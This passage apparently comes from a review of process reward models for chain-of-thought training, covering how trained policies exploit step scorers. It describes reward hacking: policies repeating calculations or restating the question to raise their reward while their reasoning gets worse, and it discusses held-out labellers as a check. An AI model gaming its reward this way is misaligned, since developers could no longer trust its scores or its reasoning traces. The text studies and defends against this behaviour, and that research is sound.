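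Existing step scorers have weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Wang and colleagues tested two process reward models on solutions whose reasoning people had checked. The scores tracked the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the quality of the steps, and lucky guesses scored about as well as good solutions. According to *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a fixed reward model also often fails to keep up as the policy's traces change during training.

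The comparison of rewards by Palandye and colleagues is a partial example. The policy they rewarded for matching reference calculations was more accurate than the answer-trained one but produced fewer valid traces. On the 45 test questions, 22% of its traces were valid, down from 56% before training. It sometimes repeated steps, which can increase its reward if the repeated calculation is right.

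This result shows that training on a step measure can make a policy's traces less valid than before, even as its answers improve. The share of matching steps on the 45 questions also fell, from 79% to 64%, so this is not a clear case of a rising score hiding worse reasoning. Palandye and colleagues could detect the drop in validity only because they assessed validity separately from the reward. They did not test the policies on unfamiliar problems.

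Yu and colleagues anticipated a similar problem when they used sufficiency as a reward. A policy could raise its score by repeating the question in its trace, which would give GPT-4o-mini the same information in both tests. They therefore measured the trained policy with a stricter version of the sufficiency test that first removes any restatement of the question. The scores still improved, so repetition doesn't explain the whole gain. But the stricter test is a variation on the reward, so the two may share other flaws.

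A labeller that played no part in training is a better safeguard. RoAR rewards similarity between traces, whereas people judged the reasoning in its blind check. Son and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol label the same traces. It too labelled the fewest traces spurious under RoAR, at 35% against 42% for plain GRPO. The human labellers' rates were 18% and 32%. The difference between the policies was 14 points with the human labels but 7 with GPT-6.1 Sol's, and with 100 problems the smaller difference could be chance.

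Developers also have to check an outside labeller on traces written after training, because its accuracy on the policy's earlier traces may no longer apply. If they then use its labels to choose between training runs, they are also selecting for traces it rates well, so they need another labeller for the final measurement.
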